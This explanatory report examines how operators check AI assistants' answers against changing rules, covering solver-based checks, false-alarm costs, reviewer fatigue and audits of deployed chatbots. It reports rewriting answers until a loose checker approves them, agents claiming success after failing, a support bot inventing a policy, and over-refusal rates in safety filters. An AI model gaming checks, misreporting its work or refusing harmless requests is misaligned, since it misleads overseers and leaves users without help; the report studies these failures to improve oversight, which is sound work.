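The FACTS Grounding prompt comes from a method for checking whether a source supports an answer. With this prompt or a single judge, almost every answer was approved after one round. Repeated rewriting is in effect a search for wording that passes. A loose checker accepts many such wordings, so its approval after ten rounds is very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

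Amazon's system resisted this much better but not completely. Its soundness on the rewritten answers was 89.9% when measured against the verdicts of the three model judges, and 93.9% when measured against the FACTS Grounding verdicts. Both are below the 99% target, although some of the disagreements will be the judges' mistakes.

### What can go wrong in translation

The proof covers only the formula, so a translation error can lead the solver to prove the wrong thing. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists typical errors that language models make when they translate sentences into logic. The models drop or reverse a negation, confuse "every" with "some", leave out a premise or add a clause that the text doesn't contain. Any of these errors could change the tenant's result.

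Comparing three translations catches errors that only one model makes but misses errors that all three share. Suppose the policy covers only objections, and a tenant asks, "Can I end my lease by email?" The closest variable is `isFormValid`, so all three models may use it and agree completely. The solver would then prove, from the new section 574b, that the tenant can end the lease by email, which section 568 forbids. A detailed description of the variable ("Applies only to objections against a landlord's termination") makes this less likely, and AWS considers such descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

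Some sentences can be correctly translated into logic in more than one way. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences in collections of translated text had more than one valid reading. Their checker lists a sentence's readings using a hand-built English grammar instead of a language model. It accepts a formula if a solver shows that the formula matches one of the readings, and it abstains if the search is incomplete. When it gave a verdict, it was almost always right, but its logic has no arithmetic, so it could not check a deadline.

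*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct verdict does not prove that the formula behind it is correct. For example, a faulty rule that accepts every email, whether or not it names the sender, gives the right verdict for a tenant who signed off with their name. A test based on that tenant would pass, so the operator also needs a test with an anonymous email to catch the error.

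Missing rules are just as dangerous. In a worked example from AWS, an assistant tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify for parental leave. The translation and the proof are both correct, but the check returns "valid" because the policy grants leave after six months and nobody had included the rule that excludes part-time staff.

An and colleagues say that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalise without human vetting. Unclear pronouns and implied time limits also cause errors. Statutes have many of these features. Section 574b, for example, relies on definitions elsewhere in the Code.

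### Delay, test design and upkeep

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because several models have to translate the answer. The system can't check a reply while the assistant is still writing it, so a chat user sees nothing until the whole text has passed. That may be acceptable for an email but is slow for a conversation.

The faulty answers in the main test came from mechanical edits, and the researchers note that these may not resemble the mistakes language models make. A stale answer, for example, is complete and consistent, and its only fault is that it uses the wrong version of the rule. The test contained no stale answers because each answer came with a single version of its document.

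All but one of the paper's authors list Amazon Web Services as an affiliation. Their version of ConditionalQA is not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison exactly. The comparison used Claude models from 2025 as judges. Newer judges may do better, but so may newer models that translate for the solver.

Like hand-written rule code, the policy has to change when the rule changes. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced a tool that helps update it. The operator supplies the new document, and the tool proposes edits to the policy, reruns the saved tests and shows the effect of each edit. A person must accept the edits before they take effect. But the tool needs a failing test to work from, so someone still has to notice the rule change and write a test for it.

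Correcting the policy does not change verdicts already issued. Among 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues found none that formally specified how to correct a published verdict, so an operator would need the stored links between clauses and past answers.

### From the verdict to the sentence the user reads

A "valid" verdict covers only the parts of an answer that the models translated. Suppose the assistant writes, "Yes, your email counts, so you can stay in the flat." If the policy has no variable for staying in the flat, the solver can prove only the first half. The system reports the second half as untranslated, but AWS's ranking of verdicts does not include that finding, so the overall result can be "valid" even though the more important claim was never checked. The operator has to look for untranslated text separately and either remove it or send it to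 another check.

The verdict also applies only to the exact text that the solver checked. In the tenancy service, the solver would check an English text, and the tenant would read a German version. If a model translates the reply after the check, shortens it or makes it friendlier, the new text is unproven.

A similar gap appears when the solver runs first and a language model then puts the result into words. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call this the narration gap. They gave five small open models a solver's correct verdict and asked them to report it. Four always reported it correctly, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. The models reversed the verdict in 61% of cases when the prompt also contained planted text that contradicted it. An old document left in a tenancy assistant's prompt might have a similar effect, although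 Huang and Deng did not test this.

In more than half of those reversals, the model repeated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. The tenant might be told, "Your email meets the form requirement, so please send a signed letter as well." A program that checks only whether the reply contains the correct verdict would pass it.

Huang and Deng recommend not using the model to put the solver's result into words. Ordinary code can turn "valid" into a fixed sentence, such as "Your email of 20 February 2025 meets the form requirement for an objection", and the model can write the explanation around it. The operator should still check that the explanation doesn't contradict the sentence. A "satisfiable" result gives the code no conclusion to print, but the code can use the solver's two scenarios to ask for the missing fact, for example "Did your email carry a qualified electronic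 signature?"

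## The cost of false alarms and missed errors

Every check flags some correct answers and misses some divergent ones, and how much these errors matter depends on the assistant as well as the check. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and 2% of them diverge from the rules in force. A check that catches 90% of the 200 divergent answers lets the other 20 reach users. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct answers, it raises 490 false alarms alongside 180 true ones, so only about one alarm in four is real.

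The same check produces a much higher share of real alarms when the assistant's answers diverge more often. If 29% of the answers diverge, most alarms are real.

| Per 10,000 answers | 2% diverge | 29% diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent answers caught | 180 | 2,610 |
| Divergent answers missed | 20 | 290 |
| Correct answers flagged | 490 | 355 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 27% | 88% |

For a base rate π, a catch rate d and a false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

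πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a check catches 90% of divergent answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 200 of 10,000 answers are divergent, 27% of its alarms are real. Catching all 200 would raise that share to 29%, while flagging 1% of correct answers instead of 5% would raise it to 65%. When errors are rare, cutting false alarms therefore increases the share of real alarms far more than catching more errors does. With the original check, half the alarms would be real if 5.3% of answers were divergent, so an operator needs to estimate how often answers diverge before choosing a check. The next section covers measured error rates.

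According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Axelsson showed that even accurate detectors swamp security analysts with false alarms when real attacks are rare, and this problem still drives alert fatigue two decades later.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured false alarms from tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were invented, about 16% of the alarms from the best independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be correct. The most aggressive model wrongly flagged 70% of genuine references, and at the same 2% rate fewer than one in 35 of its alarms would be correct. Some small open models flagged more than 95% of all references. They cost little to run, but a person would still have to check nearly every reference.

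### When an answer is worth a review

Let c be the cost of reviewing an answer, L the cost of an undetected error and p the probability that the answer is wrong. Sending the answer unreviewed costs pL on average, and reviewing it costs c. The operator should therefore flag the answer when

pL > c, or p > c/L.

If a review takes six minutes of someone paid $40 an hour, the cost of a review, c, is $4. If the loss from a missed error, L, is $400, the threshold is 1%. At that threshold, reviewing pays for itself even though 99 reviews in 100 find nothing wrong.

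In the opening example, a flagged answer has a 27% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one 0.2%, so the operator should review flagged answers and send unflagged ones. Each day, the reviews cost $2,680 and the missed errors $8,000. Reviewing every answer would cost $40,000 a day, and reviewing none would cost $80,000.

The choice between two checkers can depend on the same costs. The table applies the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured for two of their judges to 10,000 answers at a base rate of 2%.

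| Judge | Alarms a day | Errors missed | Daily cost if L is $400 | Daily cost if L is $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 451 | 63 | $27,000 | $4,300 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3,011 | 12 | $16,800 | $12,500 |

Only one in 16 of GPT-6 Sol's alarms would flag a real error, but the model is still the cheaper choice when an undetected error costs more than about $200.

Putting a price on an error is the difficult part. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) defines it as the smallest payment that would leave the organisation indifferent between taking the money and suffering the error. It prices a second of delay and an unanswered question similarly. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. By the formula above, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds about 64%.

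The formula also rests on assumptions that often fail:

- **Reviewers catch every error.** If they catch only a share r, the threshold rises to c/(rL), which is 2% for a reviewer who catches half.
- **The checker's probabilities are accurate.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best-calibrated model that Kim and colleagues tested without tools, and its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about four percentage points on average. That is four times the threshold. An operator can avoid relying on stated probabilities by having people review a sample of answers from each range of scores.
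- **Every error costs the same.** A tenant who has not yet objected and hears that a signed letter is necessary loses the postage. If that costs $5, the threshold is 80%. A tenant who gives up a flat because of a wrong "no" might lose $20,000, which puts the threshold at 0.02%. The average of $400 suits neither of them.
- **There are enough reviewers.** At six minutes each, 670 alarms take 67 hours, more than eight people can do in a working day. A team of five has time for 400.

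When a team cannot read every alarm, it has to choose which answers to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking answers by the chance that they are wrong, the likely harm, whether a reviewer could fix the error, and the cost of the review. With a budget to review 20% of the outputs, users saw nearly the same share of wrong answers under this ranking as under a ranking by risk alone. The broader ranking did better on the paper's other measure, but that advantage depends on assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

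### The day a rule changes

The calculations so far assume that each answer independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. Stale answers break this assumption because one rule change can make many of them wrong at once. At midnight on 1 January 2025, for example, every answer that listed a signed letter as a requirement for a tenant's objection became wrong.

Suppose 30 of the 10,000 daily answers concern the form of an objection, and the assistant starts getting all 30 wrong. The share of divergent answers rises only from 2.0% to 2.3%. If the check still catches 90% of divergent answers, it raises about 25 more alarms a day than the usual 670. The daily total varies by about that much by chance, so nobody watching it would notice the change.

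Counting alarms by clause makes the change obvious, because Section 574b now produces 27 alarms a day instead of the usual two or so. The operator could set a group alarm to sound when the check flags at least five of the last ten answers about one clause. At the usual alarm rate of 6.7%, about one in 4,000 sets of ten answers would meet that condition by chance. After the change, the group alarm would almost certainly sound within ten answers about the clause, which takes about a third of a day. Because the last ten answers are checked again after every new one, the group alarm would sound by chance for some clause about once a day over 10,000 answers.

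Reviewers who judge answers one at a time may each correct one odd reply without noticing the pattern. They also never see the three stale answers that the check missed, which look safe because unflagged answers are normally wrong only 0.2% of the time. Once the group alarm sounds, the operator should hold all answers about that clause, including the unflagged ones. One person can then read the clause once, instead of 27 people each reviewing an answer.

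*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general version of this method, in which a statistical procedure looks for the moment when a monitored rate changes. The rate can cover a subgroup, such as the answers about one clause. Few operators seem to watch for this kind of change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that monitor changes in the relation between inputs and correct results. Most monitoring looks for shifts in the inputs or the outputs, and on 1 January neither would have shifted, because tenants were asking the same questions and getting the same answers.

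*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law and found errors concentrated in amended law, as in the German study by Prior and colleagues. The chatbots scored 80% to 100% on settled topics such as offer and consent, but 50% to 70% on ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate, and the amendment was already years old when the chatbots were tested.

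*NitiBench+* (2026), a set of Thai legal questions, compares answers written from the current law with answers written from the law in force at the time. Using the historical text changed the average grade by 0.01 where the provision had not changed, but raised it by 0.25 for amended provisions and 0.79 for repealed ones. Agreement with the court's verdict rose much less, by 1.6 percentage points for amended provisions and 4.5 for repealed ones. A monitor that compares only yes-or-no outcomes could therefore miss many answers that are based on the wrong version of the law.

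False alarms can also cluster after a rule changes. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main set, which were mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of genuine references from 2024 and 2025. A checker that relies on its training may likewise reject correct answers about a new rule. A burst of alarms on one clause therefore means that either the answers or the checker is out of date, and someone has to read the clause to find out which.

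If the checker and the assistant share the same outdated text, the checker raises no alarms for that clause, so grouping finds nothing and the catch rate falls from 90% to zero. The operator needs another signal, such as complaints or corrections by staff, and can count those by clause too.

### What false alarms cost

The most visible cost is staff time. At $4 each, the 490 false alarms cost $1,960 a day. *HalluPeer* (2026) shows how much the number of false alarms can vary between detectors. Experts had found invented content in 20 of 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers. One detector flagged 272 reviews, including all 20, so 252 of its flags were false. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged three or four sound reviews (0.3%).

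*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to find AI agents that reported success after failing. Reviewing the 10% of transcripts that a small trained detector ranked as riskiest found 72% of these cases, and half of the flags were false alarms. Reviewing the same share as ranked by the strongest language model judge found 13%.

An operator can cut false alarms without a better model by checking the reason for each flag. Shah and colleagues gave four judges 48 answers that cited the current document. Each judge objected to between 10 and 22 of these correct answers, but only one objection was that the document had been replaced or was not yet published. A staleness check that ignores other complaints would have avoided nearly all of these false alarms. It would still have had trouble with older documents that had been amended but not replaced. Without a record of replacements,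 each judge wrongly called 6 to 9 of 48 such documents replaced.

Delay affects every user, because the system has to check correct answers too. The solver checks in the previous section take 5 to 15 seconds. Kazemi Rad and colleagues found that written reasoning lengthened their checker's average time from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds, while its average score over six test sets rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%. A false alarm that goes to a person adds a much longer wait. With 670 alarms a day, five reviewers fall 270 further behind each day.

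Some systems withhold flagged answers. Most of the evidence on this comes from safety filters, which look for harmful content rather than misstated rules. *PGuard* (2026) reports that, in real traffic, versions of one filter blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless user messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless model replies, so the 5% in the opening example is a realistic rate.

Prompting a model to be more cautious can make it refuse many more harmless requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts every unanswered harmless request against the safeguards, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused. A model without effective protection refused 8 of 100 harmless requests, and an instruction that encouraged refusal raised this to 39. Amazon's strictest solver setting approved only 14.9% of correct answers, so a service that withheld all unapproved answers would leave most users without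 help.

Withholding uncertain advice from professionals has mixed effects. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) studied clinicians on cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Their treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI, 50% with it and 55% when the system hid its uncertain advice. Hiding the advice reduced the harm from bad suggestions overall but increased false negatives.

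Reviewers may also stop reading the alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used a coding assistant that asks permission before running commands. Only 13.6% of the testers refused a clearly dangerous command shown in one request partway through each session. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

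People approve 97% of these requests in ordinary use but reject 39% of the longer plans that the assistant proposes, so they do not approve everything automatically. Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

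People miss more errors when errors are rare, even without a long queue. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote does not help at that miss rate, because if three reviewers each independently catch 48.9% of the errors, the majority catches 48.4%.

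In a field experiment on a labelling platform, 20% of the cells were cancerous, and individual workers missed about 35% to 40% of those. The alarm queue in the opening example has a similar share of real errors, 27%. If its reviewers missed errors at the same rate, they would approve 63 to 72 of the 180 divergent answers that the check caught, far more than the 20 that the check missed. Cell images differ from legal answers, so this is only a rough guide.

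Epping and colleagues reduced misses by mixing in cases with known answers, half of them cancerous, and telling workers immediately whether they were right. The workers also raised more false alarms. A tenancy service could use the same method with answers known to be out of date.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how reviewer fatigue affects the threshold for sending actions to a person. The model weighted missing the most dangerous actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, so before accounting for fatigue, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. Turan then assumed a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. Sending everything to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. The pattern follows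 from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not measure real reviewers. But an operator who ignores fatigue could set a threshold that makes the service less safe.

Other reviewers accept the flag without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this overreliance on automated output "automation bias" and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. After a false alarm, such a reviewer would reject a correct answer. Showing the rule text before the checker's verdict might help.

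A false alarm can lead the system to rewrite a correct answer into a wrong one. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models revised their own answers to questions in materials science. The revisions made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Of the correct answers that became wrong, 69.6% did so because the model identified an error that did not exist.

The method in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) corrected 10.8% of wrong answers and broke 3.9% of correct ones. Whether this raises overall accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong to begin with. As *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains, an accurate model has many more correct answers to break than wrong ones to fix. At a base rate of 2%, the method would fix about 22 of 10,000 answers and break 382. At 29%, it would fix 313 and break 277. It breaks even at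 about 27%. A system that supplies the governing rule text for the rewrite may do better, since these models mostly relied on their existing knowledge to correct themselves.

### A bank's 396 checks

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) tests a checker on real loan applications written by staff at Erste Bank in Austria. Although these are not AI answers, the checker faces the same problem of comparing a text with rules that are regularly updated. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted 36 rules from the bank's lending policy and then compared each rule with each of 11 applications, for a total of 396 checks.

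The model marked 290 of them as compliant. Of the other 106, it marked 41 as policy exceptions, which staff must document, 38 as non-compliant, 25 as missing information and 2 as needing manual review. A loan officer would therefore have had nearly ten results to review per application, although several could concern the same problem. Most of the missing information was in other documents that the checker could not open.

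The checker flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew of in these applications. It identified one of the other two but marked the application as compliant with that rule because the application already mentioned the exception. For the other, it could not determine whether conditions listed at the end of the application belonged to the new loan or an old one. The checker also found real problems that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral.

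Voboril did not measure a false alarm rate, because classifying every finding as true or false would have taken too much expert time. An expert reviewed selected findings and confirmed that some were wrong. The study shows that the checker can find overlooked problems, but not how much work it creates for each problem it finds.

### Does a wrong approval always cost more?

Voboril found that the checker flagged too much and considers this better than missing violations. The reasoning suits a bank, where a loan officer reads the application anyway, a false flag takes minutes to check, and an overlooked condition can cost the bank money for years. Turan's 50-to-1 cost ratio reflects the same view.

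Kim and colleagues stress the harm of false alarms. To flag a reference is to accuse a named author of inventing a source, and at realistic base rates most of these accusations are false. They therefore treat a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, not as a finding. They accept that catching more errors can matter more than avoiding false alarms when errors do serious harm and reviewers have time.

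The threshold formula can include this harm. If a false alarm also costs the user w, through delay or a withheld answer, flagging pays only when

p > (c + w) / (L + w).

When c is $4 and L is $400, raising w from $0 to $20 raises the threshold from 1% to 5.7%. If a false alarm harms the user as much as an undetected error does, the threshold is about 50%. Small harms also add up because false alarms are much more common than missed errors. In the opening example, the 20 missed errors cost $8,000 a day, and the 490 false alarms would cost users as much at about $16 each.

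Approving a wrong answer isn't always more harmful than withholding a correct one. On 30 March, a tenant asks whether their emailed objection counted, and the check wrongly withholds the correct "yes". If the tenant concludes that the objection failed and gives up the flat, the false alarm has done the same damage as a stale answer. An operator that counts only its own costs will overlook this damage, because it pays for the reviewer but not for the tenant's loss.

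The operator can reduce w by choosing what the user sees when the check flags an answer. For example, the message "We could not confirm whether your email counts. To be safe, get a signed letter to your landlord by 31 March" gives the tenant a step that is valid under both wordings of section 574b. If the flag was a false alarm, the tenant loses little more than the cost of delivering a letter.

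## Evidence from deployed assistants and checkers

The calculations in the previous section require two figures from real use: how often an assistant's answers diverge from the rules, and how often its check makes a mistake. Anyone can estimate the first by asking a public chatbot questions and grading its replies. Outsiders usually cannot estimate the second, because they never see the answers the check blocks.

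### Two audits of answers about voting

Voting rules in the United States suit such a test because each state has its own, many change between elections, and state offices publish the current ones. The larger of two recent audits is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, which de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) carried out for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that works on extremism and disinformation. They collected 2,400 answers from six chatbots in June 2026, and the institute published the results in September.

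The researchers picked ten states, partly because voting rules there had recently changed, might soon change or were before the courts. For each state they wrote 20 questions and asked the chatbots each one in English and Spanish. Five were leading questions built on disputed or false claims about elections, and the chatbots rebutted about nine in ten of these. The other 15 were ordinary voters' questions, such as how long an Arizona voter has to fix a mail ballot with a mismatched signature. Across the ten states, the ordinary questions produced 900 answers in each language. The researchers used the free versions of the chatbots with web search switched on.

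Before grading the ordinary answers, the researchers wrote a full reference answer to each question from official sources. A language model compared each answer with the reference and listed possible faults. Seven analysts then labelled the answers accurate, incomplete or unclear, outdated, or inaccurate for some other reason. "Outdated" answers presented an earlier election's dates or the old version of a recently changed law as current, so the label roughly corresponds to a stale answer.

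In English, 71% of replies were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the difference came from Spanish replies that gave the right core answer but left out a condition or deadline.

The 29% base rate in the previous section's example matches the share of English replies that fell short in any way. Outdated or inaccurate replies alone made up 12%, and at that base rate about 71% of the example check's alarms would be real. Neither base rate describes ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose states where they expected errors.

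GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete on 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 84%. The other four chatbots scored between 61% and 66%, too close to rank with 150 answers each. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the most trouble with time. A fifth of its English replies were outdated, and 36 of its replies treated 2025 as the current election cycle.

GPT-5.5, the most accurate model, was also the most expensive, at about $175 per 1,000 answers compared with about $17 for DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues measured a cost of $4.10 per 1,000 for GPT-6 Sol as a judge. That seems cheap compared with the price difference between the two models, but a judge can only block DeepSeek's wrong answers, so a person or another system still has to supply the right ones.

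### What the stale answers had in common

For four of the questions, 7 to 9 of the 12 replies were outdated or inaccurate. Three of these questions involved a rule that had changed, and each change would have tested a checker in a different way.

Minnesota used to require the witness to an absentee ballot to be a registered voter in the state or a notary. Since 2024, any adult US citizen can be the witness. As with the change to section 574b, the new wording permanently replaced the old, and a store of dated versions would catch an answer that gives the old rule.

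Arizona's rule is harder to store. Voters used to have five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature, but a law covering the 2024 to 2026 elections gives them five calendar days. For the election on 3 November 2026, the old deadline would be 10 November and the temporary one 8 November. A voter who followed an answer based on the old rule could be two days late. The store also needs an end date for the new rule, because the old deadline may return after 2026.

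In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling established that a date error alone cannot disqualify an otherwise valid mail ballot. Each of the six chatbots still stated, in at least one of the two languages, that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could invalidate a ballot. The ruling did not change the text of the statute, so a checker that compares answers with the statute could approve the outdated answer and flag the correct one. De Martim described this gap in stores built only from legislation.

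The audit is also relevant to using a second model as a checker. In Arizona, no chatbot scored above 70%, and all except Gemini gave the old signature deadline. The researchers attribute this to a shared lack of easily found current material. Most pairs of chatbots would have agreed on the wrong deadline. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so comparing two models would have exposed more errors there.

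A fixed test list can make an assistant seem more reliable than it is, as replies to questions about Utah show. The state asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. Of 12 replies to a question about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. An operator who tests only the narrow question would conclude that the assistant explains the rule reliably, but most users ask broader questions.

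Replies without citations were accurate and complete about a third of the time, so a lack of citations is an easily detected warning sign. Among replies with citations, neither the number nor the type of citations predicted accuracy.

The audit has some weaknesses. The researchers asked each question only once, although the same chatbot sometimes got a point right in one answer and wrong in another. They reached five of the six chatbots through APIs, which may lack the safeguards in the consumer apps, so the results describe the models more than the checks around them. Analysts marked a sample of 300 replies a second time, but the published method does not give their rate of agreement.

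### An audit that found no errors

States United's *AI and Elections* describes two smaller tests of ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results. States United, a US group that works on elections, collected 497 replies in six states in September and October 2025. It found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's replies and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026 it collected 402 replies in three states and found no errors.

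The models probably did improve, but other things changed as well. Halfway through the second round, Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 replies were such lists, which contain no statement that could be wrong. The second round also used more types of question and fewer states. Zero errors in 300 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%.

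Accurate replies were often incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its replies. Some of these omissions may be due to outdated information, since candidate lists change with every filing and withdrawal, but States United did not code outdated answers separately.

Four months later, the institute's audit found outright errors in 12% of English replies, including replies from two of the same makers' chatbots. The gap is smaller than it looks because the two groups asked different questions. States United asked mostly general ones, such as how to register and when the primary is. The institute asked about signature deadlines, witnesses and provisional ballots, where recent amendments matter more. An operator who audits an assistant with general questions may get a misleadingly low error rate.

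### New York's MyCity chatbot

Journalists look for wrong answers instead of starting from a fixed list of questions, as audits do. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, built on Microsoft's AI services and more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026) reprints that newsroom's investigation from March 2024. When its reporters questioned the chatbot, it wrongly answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, that restaurants could refuse cash, that employers could take workers' tips, and that no rules covered telling staff about schedule changes.

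Some of the chatbot's other answers were out of date. Shibu, in *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*, tested it for the magazine *Entrepreneur* the following week. It gave the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour, the rate until the end of 2023, instead of $16. It also denied that shops must display the full price including any credit card surcharge, though a law had required this since February. A short list of questions with expected answers, rerun on the day each rule changed, would have caught both errors.

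The voucher answer is harder to classify. Quartz points out that the city has banned discrimination against voucher holders since 2008, with some exceptions. The answer would have been right before then, but an outdated web page is unlikely to explain a mistake made so many years later. The chatbot may have found nothing about vouchers on its business pages and relied on its training instead, perhaps repeating a rule from elsewhere in the country. The cash answer, which missed a law in force since November 2020, could have the same cause.

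Both answers claim that a rule does not exist. A claim check that searches the same business pages would find nothing for or against them and return "undecided". If the operator lets undecided claims through, the answers reach users. A check would have caught these answers only if its sources included the housing and consumer laws, or if it treated "no rule requires this" as a claim that always needs a source.

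Asking repeatedly would not have helped much. Ten Markup staff members separately asked the chatbot the voucher question and all got the same wrong answer, although one reporter had earlier received the right one. These eleven answers have a semantic entropy of 0.44 bits, about half the 0.9-bit threshold in the earlier example, so the check would not have flagged them.

The city kept the chatbot online but added a warning not to use its replies as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether its replies could serve as professional business advice, it answered yes. Shibu found that the city had corrected some of the answers in the original article, but the one about cash was still wrong. Correcting published examples does little to fix wrong answers to questions that journalists have not tested.

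The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that in early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February, nearly two years after the first report. Building its foundations had cost almost $600,000.

The investigation shows that the chatbot gave illegal advice on basic questions, but not how often, because the reporters published the failures they found rather than a score on a fixed set of questions. A city spokesperson replied that the chatbot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers", but did not say how many answers were accurate or inaccurate. The Markup also notes that it is hard to know whether anyone acted on the false information.

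### Air Canada and a company's responsibility

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, determined who had to pay after a customer acted on a chatbot's wrong answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within days. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

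The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy. A claim check against that page would have labelled the reply "contradicted" without a version history, rule program or solver.

The cause of the error is unknown. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press overview, describes the policy as fabricated, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal made no finding on this. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the reply may have been a stored text. That text could have been correct under an earlier policy, or its author could have misread the current one. If the reply was stored, repeated sampling would have produced the same words every time, while a list linking stored answers to policy pages would have flagged it for review when the policy next changed.

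Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy through the link, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

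The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all five elements and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award is one real value for the loss from an undetected error in the previous section's threshold formula, excluding the staff time that months of emails and a legal claim must have taken.

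The negligence finding matters most to operators. The tribunal held that a company must take reasonable care to make sure its statements are accurate, and that Air Canada had not done so. A company that compared its chatbot's answers with its own policy pages could cite those checks as evidence of reasonable care. The tribunal didn't specify how much checking would be enough, and a company that logged an alarm but sent the answer anyway might be in a worse position than one with no check.

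The ruling has limited reach. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision but is a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada also argued that its contract terms protected it but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not have to interpret them. The decision mentions no warning like New York's, which told users to double-check every answer, so it remains unclear whether such a warning would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable.

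### Cursor's invented login policy

The Air Canada chatbot promised a customer too much, whereas the support system at Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, announced a restriction that did not exist. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that in April 2025 Cursor began logging users out when they switched between devices. A user who wrote to support received an email from an AI system called "Sam". The email presented "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek).

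Cursor had no such policy. Customers shared the email on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote that the answer was wrong and that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

The policy was clearly invented, since it matched no version of Cursor's terms. A checker that only looks for contradictions might still have passed it, because terms that allow several devices may not mention the number of devices. A company can list all of its own policies, whereas a tenancy service can't load every rule that might affect a tenant. If the company's list is complete, a policy missing from it doesn't exist, so the checker can label the claim "contradicted" instead of "undecided".

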